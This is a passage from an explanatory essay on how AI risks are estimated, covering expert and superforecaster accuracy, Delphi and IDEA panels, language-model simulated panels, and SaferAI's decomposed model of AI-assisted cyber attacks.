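Jackson and colleagues point out that building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it clarifies assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. The Nimrod safety case failed, but it gives some support to this view. BAE had listed the hazards individually, so a careful reader of the reports could have counted those still open and found H73 among them, which would have been impossible if BAE had written only that the aircraft was safe.

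But an explicit structure helps only if somebody looks for what is wrong with it. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because writers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hawkins accepts that this happens but argues that a better process can correct it. Hawkins proposes that writers pause each time they divide a claim and look for reasons why it might be false or why the narrower claims might not support it. For an insulin pump, they might divide "the pump is safe" into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, then ask whether those are the only hazards before going further.

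A detailed structure can also make an assessment look more complete than it is, as the car fault trees with missing branches did. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a similar warning that lists of AI risks may give a misleading sense of completeness where there is little data.

Some workshop participants whom Jackson and colleagues consulted suggested treating current estimates as lower bounds, because the models cover only some of the ways harm could occur. That is sensible if the estimates for the parts are about right. But if the assessor has overestimated the parts or ignored how defenders will react, the total may be too high even though it leaves out some dangers.

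## Do specialists and Delphi panels answer narrow questions well?

Giving each sub-question to a different specialist makes sense if specialists answer questions in their own field better than other people do. They usually know more of the relevant facts, but an assessor needs a number, often for something that has never happened, and people who know a subject well can be bad at turning their knowledge into numbers. Where researchers have been able to check the answers, the most specialised people have often done no better than their colleagues, and a few times they have done worse. Panels that follow a set procedure have a better record.

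### Predicting a laboratory trial

Many models of biological risk need an estimate of how much an AI system helps an untrained person do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, measured this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus.

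The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so (6.6%), compared with 4 of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If the models doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time.

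Some of the other results slightly favour the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence. The trial also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and joining the tasks together, and the models it tested are now old.

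The wording of the sub-question also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains for novices who used language models on biology problems they could solve at a computer. A specialist asked whether AI "helps novices with biology" could defend a yes or a no, because the question doesn't specify what kind of biology work it covers.

Before the results of the trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

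| | People | Internet alone | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. So the group that knew most about the laboratory work was the least accurate. Perhaps people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. The trial's designers also expected too much success, planning for rates of 18.8% and 40.4% even after consulting experts and running pilot tests. In a decomposed estimate, multiplying by the virologists' 40% instead of 5.2% would make the total nearly eight times too high.

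This is weak evidence that superforecasters are better, though. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' forecast for the group with language models, with a p-value of 0.065, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. This was also a single trial with a low result, so anyone who tends to give low numbers would look more accurate.

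The ranking may also depend on which number the assessor needs. To estimate uplift, an assessor could divide the second forecast by the first. The virologists' medians then imply that language models make success 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' medians imply 2 times. The pooled estimate from the trial was 1.4. The virologists may have misjudged the novices more than they misjudged the AI, but the trial was too small to distinguish 1.3 from 2.

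### How much the answer mattered

The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the result of the trial and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

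That is a small change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but it may well be reasonable, because an outbreak could start with a laboratory accident or a trained scientist, and what novices can do has little bearing on either. The forecasters did think the trial was relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

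The forecasters disagreed far more about the rest of the question. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. An expensive trial can answer one sub-question fairly well and still leave most of the uncertainty in the overall estimate.

### A capability that arrived early

An earlier study by the same institute asked for the kind of conditional probabilities that a risk model needs. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

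The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The superforecasters were wrong about this too, so generalists did not outperform specialists on every question. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. An assessor who had adjusted for a general tendency to exaggerate AI's abilities would have made the first error worse.

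The 1.5% is also hard to interpret. Although the condition had been met, the median estimate of the risk in the first survey about the Active Site trial, a few months later, was only 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But people may react more strongly to an imagined milestone than to a real one, which they reach gradually and see alongside everything that has not changed. This would be the reverse of the error that Arbital described, where people adjust too little for a surprise they have only imagined, but either error makes it hard to estimate a conditional probability well.

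The experts thought safeguards would help a great deal, though nobody has tested their estimates. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Does more expertise mean better answers?

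Questions that can be checked soon afterwards give a better idea of how specialists do in general. In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), 123 experts in six workshops answered factual questions from their own fields, such as public health, weed ecology and frog biology. They first rated one another's expertise from 0 to 10. These ratings agreed closely with how people rated themselves, even in workshops where most participants had only just met. But they did not predict accuracy. The correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after the participants discussed the questions.

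Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found much the same when 76 people forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge of a topic predicted accuracy on that topic.

In one study, specialists made slightly worse forecasts about experiments close to their own work. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) asked 138 cancer researchers whether other laboratories would get the same results when they repeated certain experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with known results found one. Their average Brier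 score was 0.40 overall, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. It was 0.44 on experiments close to their own work and 0.38 on others. Researchers whose work is cited more often did somewhat better. Because there were only five experiments and all of them failed to repeat, the scores mostly reflect how pessimistic each researcher was.

These results don't show that knowledge is useless, because nearly everyone in the studies had some relevant training and the comparisons were among informed people. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. Experts also learn to judge well where feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters. An insurer who sees hundreds of ransomware claims a year gets such feedback on the cost of an attack, but nobody gets it on the chance that an AI system will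 help someone cause an epidemic.

An assessor can use qualifications and reputation to identify people who understand a question, but not to decide which of their numbers to use. Giving each sub-question to one leading specialist is therefore risky. In the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's answer, or more accurate, with one narrow exception.

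### How a Delphi study works

Delphi is the best-known procedure for questioning a panel. It came from RAND, an American research organisation that advised the military after the Second World War. Planners wanted to know how new technology would change warfare, but McKiernan (2007) explains in *Delphi technique* that they soon met the limits of statistical forecasting, which works badly when a new technology changes the thing being forecast. RAND's researchers therefore turned to expert opinion in the 1950s.

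In a typical Delphi study, a facilitator sends every expert the same question and evidence. The experts answer separately and write down their reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the numbers and arguments without naming anyone, and the experts revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the others. But it also makes the panel depend on the facilitator to pass on what matters, as the OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method* points out.

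The IDEA protocol is a newer version that lets the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the tests by Burgman and by Hemming, each expert answered four questions about every quantity. For the chance that a ransomware attempt succeeds, these would be:

1. What is the lowest it could realistically be? (Say 1%.)
2. What is the highest? (5%.)
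3. What is your best guess? (2%.)
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest figures? (60%.)

Asking for the extremes first reduces overconfidence. Experts differ in how sure they are of their ranges, so the facilitator converts them all to the same confidence level, usually 80%. A simple way to convert a range held with 60% confidence is to stretch each side by 80/60, which turns 1% to 5% into about 0.7% to 6%. The panel sees all the converted ranges and discusses why they differ. Each expert then answers again in private, and the facilitator averages the second answers.

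The discussion partly serves to check whether participants have understood the question in the same way. In the Great Barrier Reef study, two participants moved their estimates of starfish density more than 20 starfish closer to the truth, when a density of 0.22 is enough to signal the start of an outbreak. Hemming and colleagues attribute most improvements of that size to participants clearing up what the question meant. Discussion could also have caught the two meanings of "attacker" in the ransomware example.

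In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary group discussions in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and they warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in important ways. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often did not describe the relevant conditions.

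Later tests of the version with discussion are also encouraging. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess on the reef questions in the second round, 36 became more accurate overall. After that round, six of the eight randomly formed groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Average accuracy also improved after discussion in all six workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran. Most of these gains were modest. The questions were about measurable facts, so it is unclear whether discussion helps as much with catastrophes that have never happened.

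### Why agreement is not accuracy

Panel members' estimates may move closer together because the members have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and the final numbers look the same either way. After the Active Site trial, the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together than before, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, and nobody yet knows whether the narrower range is closer to the truth.

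For this reason, IDEA does not ask panels to agree. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used the protocol with 33 participants to look for new issues involving AI. It kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that group pressure would not distort them. The discussion was meant to give participants a shared understanding of the terms.

Even people who never influence each other can share a bias, because they have read the same papers or trained in the same laboratories. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If each of n experts has a typical error of s, and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the typical error of their average is:

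s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If experts are typically wrong by a factor of ten (an error of 1.0 in powers of ten) and their errors are independent, the average of ten experts is typically wrong by a factor of about 2, and the average of a hundred by about 1.3. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of ten is wrong by a factor of 5.5 and the average of a hundred by 5.1. The other 90 experts add almost nothing because averaging doesn't remove the errors they all share. A panel of ten with different backgrounds may therefore be more accurate than a hundred people from one field.

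### Weighting experts by a test

If reputation is no guide to which experts are accurate, an assessor can test them. In a method that Roger Cooke developed from the late 1980s, experts first answer about ten or more calibration questions from their own field. The assessor knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high estimates, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance respectively that the true value is lower.

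The assessor then counts where the true values fall. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high. Suppose an expert instead has five true values in each of these four groups. Half of the true values then lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. By the standard statistical test, a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by luck about once in 7,000 times. That probability is this expert's score for statistical accuracy.

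Wide ranges are likely to contain the true value but aren't very useful, so the method also scores experts on informativeness, or how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. Some experts get no weight, and in some studies one expert gets all of it.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies that used the method, with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to terrorism. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, passed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, but most studies had at least one or two who did. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, people differed much less than in the real panels, so the real differences were not just luck.

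One test of whether the weights help on new questions set them using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, because the weighted panels were slightly worse on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. An assessor who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

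The method also improved single-figure estimates. The median of the weighted panel's combined distribution had 58% less error than the average of the experts' medians. But combining the distributions with equal weights reduced the error by 29%, so half of the gain does not depend on testing the experts. Cooke is assessing his own method, although the studies and most of the data are open to others.

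For AI risks, the hard part is finding test questions close enough to the real question that skill on one carries over to the other, since no one has a list of past AI catastrophes to draw on. Results from uplift trials could fill some of the gap. Parry and colleagues did something like this informally when they scored their forecasters on 12 questions about the Active Site trial. The 15 most accurate forecasters, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. After they learned the results, their median fell to 0.10%. However, people who predict novices' performance well may not predict epidemics well.

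### 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest Delphi study of AI risks so far, which ran from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 types of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Between rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered and why.

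"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These are some of the average probabilities:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyber attacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

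Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five still did, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These numbers are high, and the way Saeri and colleagues divided the work may have raised them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters instead of 272. This makes sense if knowledge improves estimates, but people often choose to work on a danger because it worries them, and the researchers caution that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about their own areas. Experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may also be more worried than others.

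Another part of the survey gives a rough idea of how this could affect the rankings. Experts from every field chose the three risks that concerned them most. Cyber attacks and weapons came near the top of both this list and the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the whole panel's concerns but only twentieth by severity among those who said they knew about it. The specialists seem to have been less worried about it than everybody else, although the two questions were different.

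The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability, as a weapon, or as both. If an assessor treated the 18 risks as independent and gave each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the risks were mostly the same few events under different names, that chance could be little higher than the largest figure for any single risk, 21.5%. The panel's results give a list of priorities, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

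The wide definition of a catastrophe also makes the figures hard to compare. One expert on cyber attacks may have imagined a million deaths and another $100 billion in losses. A harm that costs $20 billion a year reaches the second threshold within five years if the expert adds up the losses. The median of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic comes to about 1.5% over five years, far below the panel's 21% for cyber attacks and weapons. Some of that gap must come from the definitions, and some may come from who was asked. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that margin is wide enough that a 10% estimate could be 1%.

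### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study with human experts usually takes three or four months, and AI developers may release new models in that time. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the panel with a language model. The model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a threat analyst and someone who takes malicious software apart. Each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, the model summarises the responses as a facilitator would, and the experts then revise their answers.

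Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on three sets of cybersecurity tasks for which they knew how often various AI systems succeeded. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true values was 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tasks, most of the panels' skill disappeared, which suggests that the panels had been using information about the systems.

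This test was easier than a typical risk question, because the panel saw how similar systems had done on the same tasks. It also used only one round of answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the Delphi procedure itself helps.

The true answers to most risk questions are unknown, so the other tests compared the simulated panels with human ones. One study compared models with experts who had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The estimates of that panel and a second human panel differed by 16.6 points. On sea-level rise from melting ice, the models were close to human experts for some near-term estimates, but their median for 2050 under strong warming was about half the human median (65 millimetres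 against 120). For later dates, the two models' estimates differed by up to a factor of 2.6.

Agreement with a human panel doesn't establish that a simulated panel is right, because two human panels can be 16.6 points apart and the models, having learned from human writing, may share human biases. Still, a simulated panel can help find badly worded questions. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of AI-assisted ransomware by SaferAI, which included a question about the size of the ransom among victims who pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Once the researchers stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Because the model had written out its reasoning, they could find the misunderstanding and run the panel again without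 recalling anybody.

The weakest part of the method is its measure of uncertainty. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. In the ransomware study, experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after the feedback. Experts with the same background played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 at the end. Five simulated experts are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel, and their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

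## How has an AI hazard been split in practice, and is asking for the total better?

In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the first attempts to put numbers on a whole AI hazard by splitting it into parts. This work includes the ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated with simulated experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyber attacks. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked whether SaferAI would have done better to ask its experts for the total.

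### Nine scenarios out of 560

Cyber attacks differ too much for one model to cover them all. The SaferAI team described each possible attack by who carries it out, whom it hits and how it works, which gave 560 combinations. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others, or in which AI would hardly help. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, they kept nine. The attackers' levels come from a RAND scale that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most important operations of the most capable states).

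| Attackers | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft |
| OC2 | The same | Stealing access and selling it to other criminals |
| OC3 | The same | Overloading a service until it stops working |
| OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
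| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage |

This selection favours attacks that have happened before. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accepted that it could miss new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking by itself, but thought these would make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

### From a scenario to ten factors

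Each scenario has the same four parts as the invented ransomware example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team then split the chance of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration. A stage goes into the model only if failing at it would stop the attack.

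Some stages have several possible methods. The model combines these with AND, OR, or CHOICE, which covers cases where an attacker can try only one. In the ransomware example, an attacker who tries both a deceptive email (7%) and a stolen password (5%) gets in on 10% of attempts. If 60% of attackers try only the email and the rest try only the password, 6.2% of attempts succeed.

The team first estimated every factor for a world without AI, mainly from records of past attacks, and then one expert reviewed each scenario. To test this review, they once sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, but the Nimrod's independent adviser would have failed it, because it signed off work it had not read. Murray and colleagues point out in the cyber report that even an attentive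 reviewer may stay too close to the figures in a finished model.

### Linking each factor to a benchmark

To estimate what AI adds, the team needed a measure of what AI can do. They examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five to represent different levels of AI capability. For a given task, the experts then estimated the chance that attackers would complete a particular stage if they could freely use an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder.

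This wording makes every answer conditional on the AI system's capability, and so accounts for the most important cause the factors share. It also makes the estimates reusable, because an assessor can test a new AI system on the benchmarks and look up a value for each factor without consulting the experts again. But the benchmarks fit some factors badly. Neither tests how well an AI system deceives people, so an expert has to guess from programming puzzles how much the system would improve a deceptive email.

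Answering the questions takes a long time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. It has ten factors, each estimated at five capability levels, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. IDEA requires four numbers per estimate, so a full set is 200 numbers per round. To save some work, the team didn't ask about stages at which attackers succeed at least 85% of the time even without AI.

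SaferAI estimates that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### Combining the answers by simulation

To calculate the total, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and combines the values into a yearly damage figure. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible totals.

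Taking the whole set of answers from one expert makes a large difference to the spread of totals. Suppose one expert puts each of three factors at twice the middle value and another puts each at half. If the computer keeps each expert's answers together, the total is either eight times the middle value or an eighth of it. If it mixes them, three-quarters of the totals are only twice or half the middle value, and the result looks much more certain than either expert's view would justify. An assessor who gives each factor to a different specialist has no complete sets to draw from, so cannot preserve this dependence between the factors.

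### What the experts answered

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than with none. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from more attackers, a higher chance of success or more damage per attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The nine human experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, and their differences over quantities grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Two experts gave odd answers. One put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value, and the other gave the same answer at every capability level.

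The team also had the simulated experts answer the questions about small-firm ransomware, to compare them with the humans. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so two quantities that are each 70% too low make the total about eleven times too low. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in places. An assessor who had validated the simulated experts only on probabilities would not have expected this.

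In the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI reduced the damage. They had argued that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the ranges. For a quantity with a lowest possible value L, a most likely value M and a highest possible value H, the model takes the average to be:

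(L + 4M + H) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 200, with a range from 100 to 1,500 and an average of 400. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 220, with a range from 150 to 350. The average falls to 230, even though the expert predicted that AI would attract more attackers. This mistake would have been much harder to find if SaferAI had asked only for a total.

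### What the method keeps together and what it leaves out

The same nine people answered every question in their scenario. SaferAI kept the panel together because, as Murray and colleagues explain, estimating one factor helps with estimating the others. Since the team split the question but not the people or the information, its results provide little evidence about whether separate specialists could do the job.

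The model also has features that separate specialists would find hard to handle. In some scenarios it sets the chance of success at reconnaissance, the stage at which attackers study their target, to 100%, because an attack that fails there never starts. AI can still improve reconnaissance, but the model reflects this only if the experts raise the chances of later stages. One person estimating every stage can make that adjustment once, whereas five specialists with a stage each might all make it, or all assume that somebody else had.

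In SaferAI's models, routes that nobody listed add nothing to the estimate. Models of this kind usually include a "leak" term, the chance that the outcome happens in a way the model does not describe. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that its models do not include every path. In the ransomware example, attackers get into the network on 10% of attempts by email or stolen password. If there were also a 3% chance of getting in some other way, independent of those two, the figure would be 12.7% (1 − 0.90 × 0.97), and the expected yearly damage would rise from $100 million to $127 million. People who saw the car fault trees with missing branches put too little under "all other problems", but they put more than zero.

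The third omission is the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues expect that more people would attack if attacks worked more often, but they did not measure this. The omission matters less because experts estimate the number of attackers separately for each level of AI capability, so they can allow for the extra attackers a better system would attract. But at any one level the simulation may still combine a high success rate with few attackers, which makes the average total too low and the worst cases too rare. Defences stay fixed throughout, which probably pushes the total up.

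A subtler shortcut is that, for each stage, experts consider attackers who have completed the previous stage, not all the earlier ones. This makes no difference if attackers must complete every earlier stage to reach the next. But the stages in MITRE ATT&CK need not come in a fixed order, and an expert who thinks only of the previous one may underestimate how skilled the remaining attackers are. In the invented attack with five steps, half the attackers had a 50% chance at each step and half had a 10% chance. Among those who succeed at any one step, 43% would succeed at the next, so the shortcut gives a 1.06% chance of completing all five. The right answer is 1.56%, and treating the steps as independent gives 0.24%, so the shortcut removes most, but not all, of the error from ignoring dependence.

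### How finely to split

Murray and colleagues think finer splitting has several advantages. A narrow factor is more self-contained than a broad one, so the person estimating it has fewer considerations to keep in mind at once. Narrow factors are also easier to match with a benchmark, and they show which stage is hardest for attackers and where more research would reduce the uncertainty most.

But they also think finer splitting can make the estimate less accurate. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on everything they know about how such attacks turn out. If the assessor asks about specific methods instead, the answers will leave out any method missing from the list. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms behind the narrow questions, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen. The experts' workload is a further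 limit, because every new factor adds five estimates per expert.

The team's main rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part and the model covers each way AI might help. They stop earlier if choosing the parts would add more error than it removes, which typically happens when there are data on a stage's outcomes but not on the steps attackers take to reach them. For the most capable attackers, whose methods are largely unknown, they mostly ask about whole stages. They also don't subdivide a stage that nearly always succeeds, since the extra detail could hardly change the total.

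These rules are sensible, but they do not guarantee that the detail goes where the uncertainty is. In one scenario, criminals steal access to a network and sell it. Much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses that access for another attack. The team modelled the sellers' work in detail but estimated the buyer's success and the resulting damage only roughly. More detail about the sellers would not have much improved the estimate of total harm.

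### Roger's case for asking for the total

Roger doubts that all this work gives a better answer than a simpler question would. An assessor could describe a new AI system to experts in detail and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year. Roger guesses that this would be more accurate, mainly because a fixed set of factors leaves out things like how attackers and defenders react to each other. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, and governments may intervene if the losses grow large enough. Any of these could greatly change the total. An expert can take them into account when asked for the total, but not when asked only about one stage of an attack.

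SaferAI's researchers reply that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario. They have seen experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and their panel members told them that narrower questions were easier to think about. They also want to know where the risk comes from, so that defenders can decide what to strengthen, and a single figure for the damage would not show this. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, for example, attackers without AI are more likely to fail at privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system) than at lateral movement (spreading to other computers). With the AI systems of late 2025, the order is reversed.

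A better-written question would partly address the worry that experts have different scenarios in mind. An assessor can specify the attackers, targets and year for a total just as for its parts, and can give every expert the same figures for past damage. Experts would still disagree about how attackers and defenders will react, but that disagreement reflects real uncertainty and belongs in the estimate. The researchers concede that averaging over experts' different pictures of the future might even help, and that they have not tested this.

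Another advantage, in their view, is that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger's reply, the strongest point in the exchange, is that experts who agree on the narrow facts but not on the total must disagree about how the facts fit together or about something the questions left out. The organisers' model hides that disagreement. Suppose two analysts both accept the four numbers in the ransomware example. One expects firms to improve their defences within months and would put the total at $60 million. The other expects the profits to attract many more criminals and would put it at $250 million. The model's estimate would be $100 million with hardly any uncertainty, although neither analyst believes that figure.

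SaferAI could have checked for this with little extra work by also asking each expert for the total at each of the five capability levels, which would have meant 55 estimates instead of 50. A large gap between an expert's own total and the total calculated from that expert's answers would show that the model is missing something or that the expert had not thought the total through. Either would be worth discussing before the second round.

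The older research does not settle the argument. SaferAI's researchers cite a textbook that relies on three studies, including the one by Kleinmuntz and colleagues. The gain in that study came from taking weighted averages, while SaferAI's model mostly multiplies. MacGregor and Armstrong's finding that splitting helps with very large, uncertain quantities is more relevant to yearly damage in dollars, and it favours SaferAI. But it came from people with no special knowledge of the subject, whereas Roger proposes asking experts.

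Roger accepts that explicit reasoning makes an estimate easier to audit, and wants better data on narrow questions, but to inform an overall judgement rather than for use in a rigid formula. Roger also admits to not knowing the field well. SaferAI's researchers do not know whether the accuracy they gain on the parts is lost when they calculate the total. They think the biggest drawback is probably that the models treat attackers and defenders as fixed. They would like to ask experts for both parts and totals, and use the totals to find out where their way of splitting the risk is unrealistic, but so far they have lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

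### A trial that would decide it

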